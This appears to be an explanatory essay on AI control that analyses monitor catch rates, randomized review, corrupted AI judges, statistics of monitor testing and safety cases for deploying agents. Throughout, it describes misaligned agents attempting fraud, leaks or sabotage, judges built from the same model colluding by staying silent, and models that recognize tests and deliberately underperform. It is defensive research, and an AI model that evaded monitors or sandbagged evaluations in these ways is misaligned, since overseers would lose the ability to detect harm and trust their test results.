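A developer should choose a new monitor by what it adds to the existing ones. Suppose the developer can add only one more monitor. Monitor C catches 60% of fraud and nothing else. Monitor D catches 90% of leaks, 90% of sabotage and 20% of fraud. D has a higher average catch rate than C, 67% against 20%, but adding D raises the system's worst-case catch rate only from 36% to 49%, while adding C raises it to 74%. Taking away the agent's permission to make payments might help even more. If the agent then can't commit fraud at all, the worst case goes back to 92% without any new monitor.

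Judging a system by its worst case can be too pessimistic. The worst-case catch rate of any system, taken literally, is close to zero, because someone can always imagine a harmful action it would miss. A real model may also have little information about its monitors. If it attempts fraud 60% of the time and each of the other two kinds of harmful action 20% of the time, judges A and B together catch 59% of its attempts, well above their worst-case rate of 36%. However, a developer who relies on the model lacking this information is making a guess that is hard to check and may be wrong for the next model.

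A better way to limit the pessimism is to list only the harms the agent could do with its actual access, and to weight each by the damage it would cause. If a fraud costs $1,000 and a leak costs $1 million, an attempted fraud causes an average loss of $640 and an attempted leak $35,000. The developer should then work on leaks first, even though the system already catches nearly all of them.

### Random checks that the model knows about

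Randomness can raise the worst case without a better monitor. Suppose the agent could only leak data or commit sabotage, and the developer can afford one judge per task. Always using A gives a worst case of 20%, and always using B gives 30%. If the system instead picks A at random for a share q of tasks and B for the rest, the catch rates are

leaks: 0.95q + 0.30(1 − q)

sabotage: 0.20q + 0.90(1 − q)

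The two catch rates are equal, at 59%, when q is 4/9, or about 44%. Learning q doesn't help the model, because it still can't tell which judge will read a particular task. The developer can't do better than 59%, because if the model attempts leaks 52% of the time and sabotage 48%, each judge catches 59% of the model's attempts, and the choice between judges makes no difference.

Game theorists study contests like this as inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who can manipulate the data to hide illegal actions. The field began with arms control in the 1960s and spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. Avenhaus and colleagues explain that the theory extends statistical hypothesis testing. The inspector still has to judge from imperfect evidence, as in detection theory,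 but the inspectee now chooses what evidence to leave.

In many of these games, the inspector does best by announcing a strategy and committing to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. In a simple version, the inspector reviews a random share p of cases and recognises every violation in them. The inspectee gains g from a violation that goes undetected, loses ℓ if the inspector catches it, and gets nothing for complying. The average payoff from a violation is

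(1 − p)g − pℓ

This is negative when p is greater than g/(g + ℓ). For example, if the loss from getting caught is nine times the gain from success, reviewing slightly more than 10% of cases is enough. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses the same definition, under which inspections deter if the inspectee can expect less from illegal behaviour than from legal behaviour.

Suppose each review costs the inspector $1 and each undetected violation costs $100. If the inspector can't commit to a review rate and expects the inspectee to comply, the inspector will skip reviews to save money, and the inspectee will then start to violate. In the only stable outcome, both act at random. The inspector reviews 10% of cases and the inspectee violates in 1%, which costs the inspector an average of $1 per case. An inspector who commits to reviewing just over 10% of cases makes violating worse for the inspectee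 than complying, and pays only about 10 cents per case.

Real inspections also produce false alarms. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, account for these in games that unfold over time. They find that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspectee's best strategy is to comply when the inspector discloses the procedures beforehand.

A developer can commit to a review rate by writing it into the control protocol and having software pick the cases at random, so that a busy employee can't quietly skip them. Disclosing the rate does little harm, because the protection comes from the random selection, and the model may read about its monitors in the company's documents anyway.

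But deterrence may not work well on an AI model. A country that breaks a treaty can expect sanctions, whereas nobody knows what a model would count as a loss, or whether it would weigh that loss at all. If a model loses only a tenth as much by getting caught as it gains by succeeding, the developer has to review more than 91% of cases to deter it. A model that pursues a mistaken goal without recognising it as mistaken may not respond to the threat at all. The main purpose of random review in AI control should therefore be to catch harm, with any deterrence as a bonus.

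The chance of reviewing at least one of k harmful actions is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Random review works much better against a theft that takes many steps than against one decisive act. If reviewers check a random 10% of actions, they have a 65% chance of seeing at least one harmful action when there are ten, but only a 10% chance when there is one. If they recognise harm only 80% of the time, their chances of catching it fall to 57% and 8%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful action, they would have to check 26% of all actions when ten are harmful and 95% when only one is.

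A review may also come too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses games with a critical time, the longest an illegal activity can go undetected before the inspection has failed. If an agent plants a fault in code that the company will release next week, the critical time is about a week, and a daily review can work. For a leak of customer records, it may be less than a second, which is too short for any later review.

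Security forces use similar mathematics. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California that randomly schedules road checkpoints and dog patrols. The program assumes that an attacker can study the patrols before choosing a target, and it assigns more patrols and checkpoints to the targets where an attack would do the most damage. Attacks on airports are too rare for one airport's record to show how much the schedules help.

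Developers could allocate their reviews in the same way. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 100 of which touch live payments, and reviewers can check 100 actions in total. An uncaught harmful action would do $10,000 of damage if it touched payments and $1,000 if it didn't. If reviewers check a random 10% of all actions, a harmful payment action does $9,000 of damage on average. If they instead check 90% of payment actions and about 1% of the rest, a harmful action of either kind does about $1,000 on average. Even if the model has access to these review rates, it has no option with higher expected damage.

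### When a monitor may be corrupted

These calculations assume that the monitors are imperfect but honest. If a company builds its AI judge from the same model as the agent, and the agent is misaligned, the judge may be misaligned too. It could then recognise a harmful action and not report it.

Engineers who design sensor networks have a similar problem, because an attacker may take over some of the sensors. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, models this as a game in which the attacker chooses how often the corrupted sensors send false reports and the centre chooses how to combine all the reports. In one version with 20 sensors, eight of them corrupted, the game has no equilibrium in which each side sticks to one strategy. If the centre settles on a rule, the attacker can respond in a way that gives the centre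 a reason to change it.

Averages are especially easy to corrupt. In another of Kallas's examples, 20 sensors average their readings, and an attacker's false readings lead the network to the wrong decision. His remedy is to leave out extreme readings. Developers should be careful about doing the same with monitor scores, because a single very high score may come from the only monitor that detected the harm.

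For rules that count flags, some simple arithmetic shows how many monitors a system needs. Suppose that up to f of n monitors are corrupted, the others are always right, and the system raises an alarm when at least k of them flag a case. The corrupted monitors may all stay silent, so the honest ones must be able to raise the alarm by themselves, which requires

k ≤ n − f

The corrupted monitors may also flag everything. To stop them from raising false alarms by themselves, the rule needs

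k ≥ f + 1

Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2f + 1. Protection against one corrupted monitor therefore takes three monitors, with two flags needed for an alarm. Three copies of the same model don't provide this protection, because whatever corrupted one copy probably corrupted them all (a common-cause failure).

Honest monitors also make mistakes, so the two-flag rule is less attractive. Suppose three monitors each catch 80% of harm with a 5% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent.

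| Rule | Catch rate, all honest | Catch rate, one silent on harm | False-alarm rate, all honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough | 99.2% | 96% | 14.3% |
| Two flags needed | 89.6% | 64% | 0.7% |

If a corrupted monitor stays silent, the catch rate falls by about 3 points under the one-flag rule and by nearly 26 under the two-flag rule. The one-flag rule is vulnerable to a monitor that flags everything, but staff would notice that within hours, whereas they might never notice a monitor that stays silent on harm. For the most serious kinds of harm, a reasonable compromise is to hold the action and look more closely after one flag, and to shut the agent down only after two.

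Weighted votes need a correction too, because they count a monitor's silence as evidence that a case is harmless. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harm with a 1% false-alarm rate. Its silence multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01. If there is also a 10% chance that the monitor is corrupted, so that it never flags harm but behaves normally on harmless cases, the chance that it stays silent on a harmful case rises from 1% to about 11%. Its silence then multiplies the ratio by 0.11, which makes it about a tenth as strong as evidence of safety. Making the monitor more accurate can't fix this, because the multiplier can't fall much below the probability that the monitor is corrupted. The developer would have to find better reasons to trust the monitor or rely less on its silence.

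### What a test without misses can establish

To estimate a worst-case catch rate, developers test the monitors on harmful cases that they create. Suppose the monitors catch all the harm in n independent test cases. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − m)ⁿ

If the true miss rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 trials is about 4.9%. A developer who sees no misses in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a miss, this limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

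The trials have to be independent. If a team writes ten scenarios and makes 30 small variations of each, the monitors may respond the same way to every variation of a scenario. The 300 results may then provide little more evidence than ten would, and ten trials without a miss only put the miss rate below 26%.

A worst-case catch rate also needs separate evidence for each kind of harm. If the developer spreads 300 trials evenly over 20 kinds and the monitors miss nothing, the 15 trials for any one kind put an upper limit of about 18% on its miss rate. To be 95% confident about all 20 kinds at once, the developer has to accept a limit of about 33%. Most of the work in worst-case testing is collecting enough cases of every kind.

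Even a proven miss rate of 1% can be too high if the agent gets many attempts. If an alarm only blocks the action, an agent that makes 20 independent attempts has an 18% chance of getting at least one past the monitors. If the first alarm instead ends the session and brings in an investigator, a single agent's chance stays at about 1%. Reports of test results should therefore include what happens after an alarm.

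The hardest limitation is that the result covers only cases like those in the test. A team that thought of leaks and sabotage but not fraud would measure a worst case of 92% for judges A and B, when the true figure is 36%. Adding a new kind of harm to the test can lower the measured worst case but can't raise it. So even with unlimited trials of each kind, the measured figure is only an upper limit on the true worst case. The developer wants a lower limit, which requires a separate argument that the list of kinds is complete.

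### Weak testers and models that recognise tests

Good tests are still valuable. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using measurements of monitors to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs. It also says that future models may be able to tamper with evaluations on purpose, which would undermine the measurements.

OpenAI tests its monitoring system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only behaviour that somebody noticed. Simulated attacks can include harm that has never happened, but they are limited by the skill of the people or models that design them. If the testers are less skilled than the monitored model, the monitors will probably catch a larger share of the testers' attacks than of the model's.

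Developers can partly make up for this by giving testers advantages that the model lacks, such as full knowledge of the monitors and many attempts. A monitoring system that holds up against a well-informed tester probably has some margin of safety against a less informed model. Nobody knows how much extra skill in the model a tester's better information would offset, so the size of that margin is a matter of judgement.

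Independent testers help because they don't share the designers' assumptions. In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported gaps in the company's monitoring as it stood in July. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, which METR has not evaluated.

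Tests that depend on the model's own behaviour have a different problem. Suppose researchers ask a model to attempt harm in a simulated company to see whether the monitors detect it. If the model recognises the test, it may make a weak attempt or none at all. OpenAI discusses this awareness of evaluations as part of a wider question about whether the results of its fixed tests hold outside those tests.

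The effect on the numbers can be large. Suppose the model recognises a share r of the tests and the monitors always catch it in those, because it isn't really trying. If the true miss rate is m, the measured one is

(1 − r)m

If the model makes no serious attempt in 80% of trials (r) and the monitors miss 10% of serious attempts (m), researchers would measure a miss rate of only 2%. At the same r, 300 trials without a miss would include only about 60 serious attempts, so the miss rate on serious attempts could be as high as about 5%, rather than 1%. Researchers rarely know r, so they can't correct for it.

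Harmful cases that people write in advance avoid part of the problem, because the suspected model doesn't have to cooperate. But an AI judge may recognise an artificial case and read it more carefully than usual. Mixing the cases into real traffic makes this less likely, especially if they resemble the agent's ordinary work. OpenAI also lists deployment simulation among its methods. A simulation should be harder to tell from real use than a fixed set of questions, but a sufficiently capable model might still notice the difference.

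### Safety cases

A catch rate is only part of the reasoning behind a decision to deploy a model. Someone also has to show that the monitors run, that staff respond in time, and that the tests covered the right kinds of harm. In aviation and nuclear power, companies collect this reasoning in a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk".

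A safety case begins with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the payments agent, the main claim might be that the agent can't do serious harm before somebody stops it, even if it is misaligned. The case could rest on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors check everything the agent does | A comparison of the monitors' logs with an independent record of its actions | Actions missing from both records |
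| They catch at least 90% of each listed kind of harm | Separate tests for each kind | Testers who are weaker than the model |
| The list covers all the serious harm the agent could do | A review of its access and permissions | Harm that nobody thought of |
| Staff can stop the agent in time | Timed drills | Many alarms at once |

Writing the claims down separately shows where the argument is weakest. For example, a developer with an excellent test report might find that nobody has checked whether staff could stop the agent overnight. Separating the claims also guards against overconfidence, because even if reviewers are 95% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

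OpenAI is still building towards safety cases. The September guidelines propose requiring structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation, and the company is working on a framework to codify these practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards the company uses at each stage. These are mainly closed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. A full safety case would need evidence that each of these safeguards works.

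The September guidelines call safety cases an "aspirational north star" and say it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The company attributes this to the new and complex behaviour that emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft engineer can use decades of records of how the same parts fail, but an AI developer may have only a few months of experience with a model before replacing it.

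A company may also collect only evidence for the conclusion it wants. This is easier to spot in a safety case than in an informal assurance, because a critic can attack each claim separately. But the critic needs access to the evidence and enough independence to reject the argument. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure environment on site, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and rules for resolving disputes and publishing findings. These rules matter because Goodfire, for example, could profit if the assessors concluded that companies need more interpretability tools.

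### Whether assessments can keep up with more capable models

Sceptics have good reasons to expect that assessments will fall behind. Outside testers can take months to finish and publish their work, and the October findings described a system that OpenAI was already changing. A new model may also be better at recognising tests and at finding ways to cause harm that its testers didn't consider. AISI has found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, so the same test on the same monitors may produce a less reliable result with each new model.

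Defenders can reply that assessors get better tools too, since they can use the newest models to write harmful cases, read logs and look for errors in a safety case. Assessors who work inside the company can also examine the current system instead of an older one. This reply is fairly convincing for finding weaknesses, because a person can check a weakness that a model points out. It is less convincing for showing that no serious weaknesses remain, especially if the model helping the assessors is closely related to the one being assessed.

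Some claims also stay valid longer than others as models improve. Whether the monitors cover all of a company's traffic depends mostly on the company's own software, and a stronger model can't predict a random draw any better than a weaker one if it can't reach the machine that makes the draw. A worst-case catch rate goes out of date sooner because it depends on what the model can think of.

Assessments don't have to keep pace with the models if developers are willing to delay deployment until the assessments are done. A company could put a more capable model into the payments agent but keep the old model's restrictions, with a person approving every transfer to an outside address, until testers have measured the monitors again. The company would get less use out of the new model in the meantime. Competitors may not wait, and a company that expects them to go ahead will find it harder to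 hold back.
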